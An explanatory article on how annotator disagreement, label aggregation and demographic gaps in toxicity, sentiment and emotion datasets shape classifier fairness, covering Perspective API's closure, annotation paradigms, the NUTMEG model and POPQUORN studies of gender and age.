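# Annotation bias and demographic gaps in emotion, sentiment and toxicity datasets, and their effect on classifier fairness

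## How toxicity, sentiment and emotion classifiers get their labels

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category. Toxicity classifiers detect abusive or hostile language, sentiment classifiers separate favourable from unfavourable opinions, and emotion classifiers identify the feeling a text expresses. Most learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled by hand. Annotators often disagree, as when one reads a remark as a joke and another as an insult, and someone has to decide what the classifier should learn from the conflicting labels.

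### The three tasks and their uses

Much of the field has used a definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the scoring service Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that may well make someone leave a discussion. "Nobody asked you, sweetheart, let the men talk" would probably qualify, though it contains no swear word and some readers would not be bothered by it.

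Sentiment labels are usually negative, neutral or positive, or points on a scale such as one to five stars. A typical hard case is a product review that mixes praise and complaint, such as "The battery lasts two days but the strap broke within a week". An emotion classifier picks from a list of feelings such as anger, fear, sadness and joy. Because "They have moved my operation again" doesn't name a feeling, one annotator may choose anger and another fear. These tasks overlap with toxicity labelling, but a text can be negative and angry without being toxic, as in "I hate this disease", which no sensible moderator would remove.

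In 2026 companies run sentiment classifiers over reviews, survey answers and support requests, and social scientists use toxicity, sentiment and emotion classifiers to track public mood across more posts than they could read. In moderation, a classification error can make someone lose a post or an account. The digital-rights group EFF wrote in July 2026 that automated moderation had become "the new norm". Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for more of the content enforcement on its apps and rely less on outside contractors, but that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts. By June large language models had replaced about half of the company's human review requests, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*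 (2026).

Language model developers also use toxicity classifiers to score model outputs and filter training data. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective for such purposes by 2023, according to a Jigsaw engineering manager in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

### From a comment to a label

Suppose researchers collect the "sweetheart" remark from a Wikipedia talk page, where editors argue about an article, along with many thousands of other comments. Jigsaw lists two public datasets of this kind. For one, 4,000 annotators judged whether 100,000 comments were personal attacks. Each comment received ten judgments, so each annotator made an average of 250. For the other, 5,000 crowd-workers rated about 160,000 comments for toxicity.

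The annotators follow guidelines that fix the possible answers and may set out rules to apply or ask for a personal opinion. For Perspective's toxicity model, the scale ran from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy", according to an archived copy of Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*. Suppose ten people judge the remark on a yes-or-no scale, and four call it toxic.

Training usually requires one answer per comment, so the makers of the dataset combine the ten. Under a majority vote, the comment is labelled "not toxic" because most annotators chose that answer. Averaging gives 0.4 instead, which reflects the split, but applying a cut-off of 0.5 removes that information. Either result is an aggregated label. If the makers also release the ten separate answers, the dataset has disaggregated labels. Researchers need those answers and some record of who the annotators were to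 check later whether the four dissenters had something in common.

Majority voting is common and rests on the assumption that each text has one true label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that researchers have come to doubt this assumption. They trace disagreement to the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (vague guidelines, awkward scales) and the annotators themselves. Some of it is noise. In a study they cite, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When people have understood a text but read it differently, the disagreement is called label variation.

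Developers then divide the dataset into a training part and a test part. They adjust the classifier until its output matches the aggregated labels in the training part as closely as possible, then use the test part to measure how well it does on texts it wasn't trained on. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, described its first model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Because the six outvoted the others on the "sweetheart" remark, the classifier learns to let such sentences pass if the remark is in the training part, and is marked wrong for flagging it if it is in the test part.

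### Author, target and annotator

The remark has an author, a target group (women) and annotators who judged it. "Bias against women" can refer to women in any of these roles. A classifier could wrongly remove a larger share of posts by women than by men. It could miss attacks on women, or flag harmless posts merely because they mention women. The dataset could also contain few judgments from women, or many that other annotators outvoted.

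These problems can occur separately. Hiring an equal number of women and men as annotators would not guarantee that posts by women fare as well as posts by men. One person can also have more than one role, as when a gay author reclaims a slur used against him.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a paper on the closure of Perspective, gathers studies in which the service flagged African-American English too readily. Other studies found that it disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, and missed hate against marginalised groups. The pattern suggests that the model reacts to surface features such as identity terms and dialect markers. Perspective's documentation does not cover the annotators' demographics, beliefs or guidelines, so outsiders cannot establish whether the problem with dialect comes from who the annotators were, what instructions they had or which texts they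 saw.

A demographic gap is the absence or shortage of a group among a dataset's authors or annotators. Among annotators, these gaps often result from ordinary hiring practices. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili had inconsistent and inaccurate labels, partly because few of the annotators spoke the languages.

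### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how well their annotators agreed, and a raw percentage is a poor way to do it. Most comments are harmless, so two people who answered "not toxic" nearly every time would agree a great deal without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if the same labels fell on the comments by chance:

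$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the smallest worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two annotators, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. If the items are comments and 1 means "toxic", Meg and Owen agree that one comment is toxic and five are harmless, and disagree on the other four.

Observed disagreement is 4 in 10, so $D_o = 0.4$. For the chance figure, pool all 20 labels, of which 6 are "toxic" and 14 "not toxic". Two labels drawn from the pool at random, without putting the first one back, differ with probability

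$$D_e = 2 \times \frac{6}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \approx 0.442$$

and so $\alpha = 1 - 0.4/0.442 \approx 0.095$. The two agree on 60% of the comments, which sounds passable until one notices that chance alone would have produced about 56%.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds don't fit toxicity well because alpha treats annotators as interchangeable, so careless annotators and two groups with settled, opposite views can produce the same low figure. A researcher who discards every comment with low agreement removes the comments on which such groups disagree as well as those that were labeled carelessly.

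### Two kinds of error

A toxicity classifier can flag a harmless text (a false positive) or miss a toxic one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses. The invented counts below are for one classifier that has processed 1,000 comments from each of two groups of authors.

| Authors | Aggregated label | Flagged | Not flagged | Error rate |
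|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Toxic (100) | 80 | 20 | False negative rate 20% |
| Group A | Not toxic (900) | 45 | 855 | False positive rate 5% |
| Group B | Toxic (100) | 80 | 20 | False negative rate 20% |
| Group B | Not toxic (900) | 135 | 765 | False positive rate 15% |

The classifier catches toxic comments equally well in both groups, but it is three times as likely to flag a harmless comment from group B as one from the other group. This kind of difference in error rates between groups is called a disparity. It can't be seen from the overall accuracy, which is 89%.

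The false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong have different denominators, so they can differ widely. In group B, the false positive rate is only 15%, but 135 of the 215 flags, or 63%, are wrong. Published reports do not always make clear which of the two they give. According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time", while hate speech slipped through in many instances. The 77% could refer to all harmless Arabic posts or only to the deletions, and the first would be a vastly larger number of posts.

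All these counts also treat the aggregated label as the truth. If the "sweetheart" remark is labeled "not toxic", flagging it counts as a false positive, even though four of the ten annotators found it toxic.

### Perspective API and what comes after it

For years, the standard way to measure a text's toxicity was to send it to Perspective. This free service scores text in 18 languages between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Websites use the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments or let readers filter what they see. The New York Times built its moderation on a tool of this kind. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

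Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

Researchers had come to rely heavily on Perspective API. Of the 241 papers that *Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys, 83 used the API as a baseline for comparison, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 were social science studies and 29 used it to filter training data. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, so results could change over time without researchers knowing why. Scores were also not comparable across languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

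Researchers also used Perspective to label data. They scored texts with it, applied a cut-off such as 0.7, which they often did not report, and treated the resulting labels as ground truth for training new classifiers. They then tested those classifiers against Perspective's labels too, so a classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes still scored well. The new classifiers were two steps removed from the human annotators, and nobody could find out who those annotators had been.

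It is unclear how much damage this loop did, because *Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper that relies on qualitative evidence and a literature search and does not measure the effect. Perspective's faults are also unusually visible because Jigsaw published training data, model documentation and its own bias tests. No comparable evidence exists for closed competitors. The paper also releases Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that the scores can still be studied.

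Users are moving mainly to large language models. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people who relied on its Perspective plugin are advised to set up a general language model instead. Specialised open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

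Human labels still play a part when a language model makes the decision, although language models now also do some of the annotating. Meta's moderation models learned in part from human reviewers' earlier rulings on appeals, according to heise online. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average, a comparison that required someone to decide the correct answers. Some employees complained that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects these complaints.

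### An argument in four premises

Xu and Jurgens express a common worry that aggregating labels by majority vote can hide the perspectives of minorities and lead to biased models. The full argument, which ends with the classifier's errors, has four premises.

1. Groups of annotators, such as women and men or younger and older people, label the same texts differently.
2. Aggregated labels keep the view of the larger group.
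3. Classifiers that learn from these labels reproduce that view.
4. Their errors therefore fall unequally on groups of people.

Each premise needs its own evidence. If women and men mostly give the same answers, a majority vote hides little disagreement between them. If the annotators outvoted on each comment come from every group, the vote overrides individuals rather than a particular group. A classifier may also learn to penalise something in the texts, such as an identity term, that no annotator meant to penalise.

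The step to the fourth premise is the least secure because the earlier premises are about annotators, while the errors affect the people who write the texts and the groups the texts target. Outvoting women annotators does not necessarily harm women writers. A disparity alone is also not enough to infer its cause. Perspective flags African-American English too readily, as the argument would lead us to expect, but without a record of the annotators, nobody can tell whether outvoting a minority of them contributed.

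## What a label measures

Two annotators who agree about a comment may still label it differently because they are answering different questions. In *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP* (2023), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues had 40 people rate 1,000 Polish internet comments from 0 to 10 on 26 scales. On the "offensive to me" scale, 96% of the ratings were zero, compared with 68% on the "offensive to someone" scale. If a dataset maker asks only "Is this offensive?", each annotator has to choose which of these questions to answer, and nobody can tell from the labels which one they chose.

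### Five kinds of label

A label can record the annotator's own reaction, the annotator's guess at what the author felt, the author's own report of that feeling, or whether the text breaks a written rule. It can also be taken from something not written as a label, such as an emoticon or a review's star rating.

The first of two invented texts is a post: "Grandma crashed the till again, so nobody gets home before ten :)". Its author is a 58-year-old cashier writing about herself, whose colleagues call her Grandma. The second is a review: "Bought this tablet for my mother. She has stopped asking me for help with it." The mother has put the tablet in a drawer, and her son gave it four stars because it was cheap and arrived quickly.

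| What the label records | The post | The review |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own reaction | Offensive to one reader, funny to another | Tempts one reader to buy, leaves another cold |
| Annotator's guess at the author's feeling | Annoyance | Satisfaction |
| Author's own report | Embarrassment | Disappointment |
| Written rule | Broken, if the rule bans mocking anyone's age | Neutral, if "positive" requires a stated merit |
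| Stand-in | Positive (smiling emoticon) | Positive (four stars) |

The right row depends on the use. A moderator needs the fourth, and a service that looks for users in distress needs the third. Authors' own reports of their emotions are scarce, and most emotion datasets contain guesses instead. One exception is the peer-support network TalkLife, where users tag their posts with a mood.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how good such guesses are. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked the emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and is lowered both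 by missing emotions the writer ticked and by adding ones the writer didn't. Averaged across the emotions, annotators who resembled the writer scored 0.32, the others 0.28 and five language models, now several generations old, 0.40.

The guessers did well on posts containing words such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove.", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. When Li and colleagues took the majority label of the three dissimilar annotators, the median F1 per post was zero, so on at least half of the posts the vote matched none of the author's emotions. One likely reason is that three people choosing from such a long list can each pick a plausible emotion without any two agreeing.

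Authors' reports of their own emotions are also an imperfect standard. The posts were up to a year old, so some authors were relying on memory, and many ticked "neutral" for posts that showed clear signs of emotion.

Annotators' answers also depend on whether they are asked if something breaks a rule or if it fits a description, even when the two are equivalent. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. Annotators were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constituted it. Fleisig and colleagues infer that people consider the likely consequences, such as a penalty for the wearer. A moderation system trained on descriptive labels ("Does this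 comment contain an insult?") may therefore be stricter than the same annotators would be if they were enforcing a ban on insults.

### Inviting opinions or enforcing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ask dataset makers to choose between two approaches. In descriptive annotation, they invite annotators to give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they tell annotators to set their opinions aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines.

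To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
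| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the descriptive and control groups, chance would have produced about 67% agreement, which is why kappa is so low there. The control group is the most relevant to interpreting existing datasets. Its members had a definition and an impersonal question, but they agreed no more than people asked for their feelings, and disagreement within each group fell on much the same posts. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity gives annotators about as much guidance as the control group had, so labels based on it alone probably record opinions, even if the makers intended otherwise.

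The prescriptive group could agree closely and still have applied the rule incorrectly. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats annotation as measurement and separates reliability, whether a repeat would give the same result, from validity, whether the result measures the right thing. Agreement is evidence only of reliability, since ten annotators could all label the cashier's post "annoyance" and be wrong about what she felt.

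Prescriptive labels suit a platform that has to train a classifier on its own content policy. Outsiders can also read the written rule and challenge it. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the makers can try to fix the problem, though they will never close every gap. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues mention, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each text, since most datasets don't include the reason for a label. For the post about the till, such a record would show whether an annotator had applied the ban on mocking someone's age or an exemption for jokes.

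Descriptive labels can show who objects to what, which texts divide people, and how many users would accept a given decision. They don't determine which decision a classifier should make. They also require a representative sample of some population, which is expensive to collect. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but only for 15 texts. Most datasets have a handful of annotators per text, so they can't replace a survey.

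In their judgment, most dataset makers had chosen neither approach, and the resulting labels neither represent a range of opinion nor follow a consistent rule. The choice also affects the second premise of the argument, that aggregated labels keep the view of the larger group. A majority vote can correct a misreading when annotators are applying a rule, but it discards valid answers when they are giving opinions. The scheme fits emotion less well, because neither a survey of readers nor a guideline can establish what the cashier felt.

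### Error, ambiguity and label variation

Suppose annotators disagree about whether the till post is offensive. One may have skimmed it and reacted to the word "crashed", which would be an error. The guidelines may not cover jokes about oneself, or it may be unclear from the post who Grandma is. Both are forms of ambiguity, although Harvey and colleagues use that word only for unclear instructions and call a text with too little information "impossible" to label. Two annotators may also understand the post but disagree about whether jokes about age are offensive, which is label variation.

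In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. She defined variation more broadly, as any plausible difference in labels, including differences that come from an ambiguous text or an unsure annotator.

Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. Retraining annotators helps with errors, clearer instructions help with gaps in the guidelines, and an option such as "cannot tell" identifies texts that lack context. Differences of opinion remain unless a rule overrides them. Managers often do not check which cause applies. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, cite a 2025 study in which managers treated all low agreement as error, rejected large batches of work and refused to pay for it. Where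 the task was unclear, this punished careful annotators without fixing the task.

Annotators' reasons can help to show whether they read a text differently or apply different standards to it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Those who gave the same type of reason were highly likely to choose the same label. That task has little to do with toxicity, but the method would also work for toxicity labels. If one annotator writes "she is mocking an old woman" and another writes "she is joking about herself", they have read the text differently. Two annotators who both write "she is joking about herself" but choose different labels have different standards.

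### Asking the same person twice

A cheaper check is to show annotators the same text again later. Annotators with a settled opinion should repeat their label, while those who guessed or weren't paying attention often will not. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to classify texts. It classes a text as subjective if annotators differ from each other but each repeats their own label. If they also contradict themselves, it classes the text as ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled.

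Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 texts from each of four English datasets, choosing texts that had already produced high disagreement. Sixteen crowd-workers labelled all the texts, then labelled them again two weeks later. The figure of about 25% inconsistent answers comes from this experiment. For offensive language, two people gave the same label 68.3% of the time, and one person repeated their own label 74.4% of the time. For sentiment, the figures were 63.6% and 69.2%.

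These figures differ by only about six points in each task. Two people disagreed about offensiveness in 32% of cases, and a single person disagreed with their own earlier label in 26%, so individual inconsistency could account for most of the apparent disagreement between people on these texts. The sample was small and the texts were unusually hard. Even so, a single label from each person is weak evidence of what that person thinks, and a claim that women and men label differently has to rest on averages over many labels.

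Two researchers trained in computational linguistics sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories were not significantly related to how consistently the crowd-workers had labelled the texts. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language and 0.11 for sentiment. Researchers can measure how unstable labels are by repeating the annotation, but they have not yet been able to explain the instability this way.

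Other samples show similar instability. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found 74.5% self-agreement on hate speech over a similar interval. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues examined three of their 40 annotators who had rated some texts twice, knowingly or not. The annotators seldom repeated their exact ratings often enough to count as good agreement. Counting a difference of one point as a match raised agreement by 55% on average, so the fine scale was part of the problem. The annotators changed their ratings of negativity more often when the repeat came on a different day, and then tended to rate the text as less negative. The researchers suspect that people get used to unpleasant material. Three annotators provide weak evidence at best, but if the researchers are right, a label depends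 partly on when in the job the annotator reached the text.

Few dataset makers check whether annotators give the same item the same label when they see it again. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported such repeated labels.

### Separating noise from group differences with NUTMEG

Older statistical models estimate each text's true label and each annotator's reliability at the same time. They treat annotators who often disagree with the consensus as unreliable and give their labels less weight. If older women made up a fifth of the annotators and consistently objected to jokes about age, such a model could discount their labels as it would those of careless workers.

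Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, change one assumption. Instead of one true label per text, their model allows one per group of annotators. Call the label of group $k$ for text $i$ $T_{ik}$. Annotator $j$, who belongs to that group, labels attentively with probability $\theta_j$ and then always gives the group's label. Otherwise $j$ is "spamming" and picks label $a$ with probability $\xi_j(a)$, whatever the text. The chance of seeing label $a$ is therefore

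$$P(A_{ij}=a \mid T_{ik}) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}]$ is 1 if $a$ is the group's label and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose two annotators over 50 are attentive 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random between "offensive" and "not offensive". Each gives their group's label with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If both label the till post "offensive", the odds that this is the over-50s' label are $0.9^2 : 0.1^2$, or 81 to 1, regardless of how many younger annotators chose "not offensive". If the two disagree, their labels cancel out. Nobody knows the annotators' reliability beforehand, so the model estimates both their reliability and the groups' labels from the whole dataset. Annotators who often disagree with their own group get a low $\theta_j$.

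Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known correct labels. The data had 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 texts with five labels each. As the groups disagreed about more of the texts, majority voting and four established models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and lost little accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles.

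The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the artificial annotators behaved as the model assumes. Even so, NUTMEG needed many labels per text when one group was small. With 30% of annotators in the minority, five labels per text gave 92% accuracy, but with 10%, even fifteen labels gave lower accuracy. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare. Researchers who use it to test whether women and men label differently could therefore find a difference that is partly an artefact.

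Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real labels from POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that also records the annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers to predict the spread of labels within each group, and evaluated them against annotators whose labels were not used in training. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual label. For offensiveness, which is closer to toxicity, the methods did not differ significantly. They conclude that offensiveness ratings varied a great deal between individuals but not systematically between these groups.

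That result also shows that NUTMEG counts any disagreement with an annotator's own group as spam, even when it is honest. A woman who disagrees with most women is outvoted, just as she would be in an ordinary majority vote.

### One label or every label

The best argument for a single correct label is that a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and it owes every user the same rule. A classifier that reproduces ten annotators' opinions does not give the platform such a rule. A dataset that preserves every label also includes those of crowd-workers who click through tasks for the money. And if conscientious people contradict themselves a quarter of the time on hard texts, many of the dissenting labels that a vote removes were never anybody's considered view.

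The opposing position, perspectivism, holds that differences between annotators are information that datasets should keep. Fleisig and colleagues accept that spam is a problem but reject using agreement to detect it. Dataset makers can instead include control texts on which all attentive readers would agree, or check how long annotators took. A platform that needs a single decision can still make one while acknowledging that annotators disagreed. For example, it can openly decide that three objections out of ten are enough to send a post for review.

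There are arguments for perspectivism beyond good record-keeping. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people who build datasets often confuse two meanings of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she may be the only one who recognises a slur against her own community. In that case, the average reflects the other annotators' prejudice or ignorance. A vote gives her label the same weight as those of people who know less and have nothing at stake. The vote also isn't democratic in any useful sense when the voters are whoever signed up for the work and a few prolific annotators may supply most of the labels.

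Defenders of a single label can answer that perspectivists only postpone the choice of whose view prevails. They can add that a dataset with every perspective includes those of people who see no insult in a comment because they share the writer's contempt. According to Fleisig and colleagues, most perspectivist papers still evaluate their models against majority-vote labels, even when the models predict each annotator's label separately, because the field has no accepted way to judge a single output against many opinions. Asking members of a small minority to label abuse against their own group also burdens them, and recording who they are puts their privacy at risk. Xu and Jurgens add that a model with few labels from a group may predict a stereotype of that group's views.

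For a platform with a written policy, the argument for a single label is stronger than the argument for keeping separate labels, provided that the annotators apply the policy and the people it affects had some say in writing it. The argument for a single label is much weaker for the many toxicity datasets whose annotators had little more than a short definition, because there the majority label is the most common opinion in an arbitrary sample. Keeping the separate labels adds little expense once they have been paid for, though it carries a privacy risk, and anyone who wants a majority vote can still compute it.

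## How far annotators' gender and age change their labels

The argument's first premise is that groups of annotators label the same texts differently. Testing this takes many labels because individual annotators often contradict themselves. Researchers who have tested it disagree about whether gender affects labels and whether the age differences they found are real. Part of the disagreement arises because they used different kinds of text. Much of the rest is about statistics, particularly how to count 50 labels from the same person.

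### Studies that found differences

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that weren't aimed at anyone. The participants were 54% women and 45% men, and they also answered questions about their beliefs.

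Sap and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that women tended to rate anti-Black posts as more toxic than men did. Annotators' beliefs had the strongest links to their ratings. People who endorsed racist statements, wanted no limits on offensive speech or leaned conservative rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, while those who thought hate speech does harm rated them as more racist. In a second study, they imitated an ordinary dataset by dividing 571 posts among 173 annotators, with six annotators per post, and beliefs again predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts. Their main analysis did not cover age.

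Gender may affect labels partly through annotators' beliefs. Sap and colleagues cite earlier research in which men valued free speech more than women did and women saw more harm in hate speech. If so, hiring equal numbers of women and men from one political camp would not balance the labels. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* studied 109 people who labelled misogynistic tweets and found that political leaning, moral integrity, personality and sexist attitudes all significantly affected how readily they chose "hate speech".

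*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) also looked at age. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. For the offensiveness part, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). Pei and Jurgens included many borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most for these. Another 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, also from 1 to 5.

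They then estimated how much each group's ratings differed from a reference group's, after adjusting for some comments being more offensive than others. The table gives some of these differences in points on the five-point scale. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

| Annotators | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
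|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.02 | −0.04* |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.24* | −0.05 |
| Aged 25–29 | Youngest group | −0.19* | +0.29* |
| Aged 40–44 | Youngest group | −0.04 | +0.14* |
| Aged 50–54 | Youngest group | −0.14* | +0.31* |
| Aged 60–64 | Youngest group | +0.31* | +0.25* |
| Over 65 | Youngest group | +0.12* | +0.21* |

Women and men gave almost the same offensiveness ratings. Their politeness ratings differed by 0.04 points, which is statistically significant only because there were 25,000 ratings and would hardly ever change a label. Age made more difference. People aged 60 to 64 rated the same comments about half a point higher than people aged 25 to 29. Pei and Jurgens suggest that this is because older people are less used to how Reddit users write.

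Offensiveness ratings barely differ between the youngest annotators and those in their late fifties, jump by 0.3 points at 60, then lose most of that rise after 65. Ageing itself seems unlikely to explain this pattern. The 262 annotators are split into ten age bands, averaging only 26 people each, so a few unusually strict annotators could produce the jump.

### Little sign of gender in four other datasets

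*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) examined four datasets for tasks less closely tied to identity than toxicity is. Two concern emotion and sentiment, and the others concern word similarity and what a sentence implies.

They first compared the spread of women's and men's ratings. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they randomly split the annotators into two groups up to 10,000 times and counted how often these groups differed more than the women and men did. Because they shuffled annotators rather than individual labels, one unusual annotator could not make a gap look more certain than it was.

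| Dataset | Men | Women | Texts or word pairs | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | Not significant (p from 0.28 to 0.61) |
| Sentiment | 736 | 744 | 14,071 | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Word similarity | 196 | 157 | 498 | Just short of significant (p = 0.053) |
| Sentence implication | 282 | 211 | 1,200 | Not significant (p = 0.76) |

In the sentiment data, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women, who more often chose "neutral" or one of the extremes. This is a difference in how people use the scale, and it would largely disappear if a dataset maker merged the five options into positive, neutral and negative. Biester and colleagues corrected for running several tests, but they chose which options to compare after looking at the bar charts, which makes a low p-value easier to get.

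The emotion result comes from one of the few tests of gender in emotion labelling, but the test was too small to find a difference that might well exist. Six annotators can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the split by gender produced the largest gap of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten. In the charts, men gave more ratings near zero, but one or two unusual annotators may account for that.

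Biester and colleagues also checked whether women agreed more with the combined label of other women than with that of men, and whether men agreed more with that of other men. They found no significant difference in any dataset. The number of labels combined seemed to affect agreement more than the gender of the people who gave them.

### One baseline per annotator

Some annotators are strict about everything and others are lenient. Suppose three of the 26 people in an age band are very strict, and each gives 50 high ratings. An analysis that treats these as 150 independent pieces of evidence will make the whole age band appear strict, with high statistical confidence.

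Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoid this by giving every annotator a personal baseline. In simplified form, their model for the rating $y_{ij}$ that annotator $j$ gives text $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta x_j + u_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $x_j$ a trait such as age, $\beta$ the effect of that trait, $u_i$ the text's own offensiveness, $a_j$ the annotator's strictness and $e_{ij}$ whatever is left. Pei and Jurgens had included $u_i$ but not $a_j$.

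Maurer and colleagues reran the POPQUORN offensiveness analysis both ways. Each cell below gives the estimated difference, followed by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples.

| Comparison | Without baselines | With baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.021 (0.020) | −0.015 (0.072) |
| Aged 25–29 and over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) |
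| Aged 60–64 and over 65 | +0.196 (0.051) | +0.190 (0.180) |

The estimates barely move, but the standard errors grow to about 3.5 times their former size, and every significant difference between groups disappears. A standard formula from survey research shows where the factor comes from. If each person gives $m$ ratings and a share $\rho$ of the leftover variation is due to personal strictness, the correct standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

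$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 50$, a factor of 3.5 means $\rho$ is a little under a quarter. POPQUORN's 13,000 offensiveness ratings then give only about as much information about age or gender as 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people.

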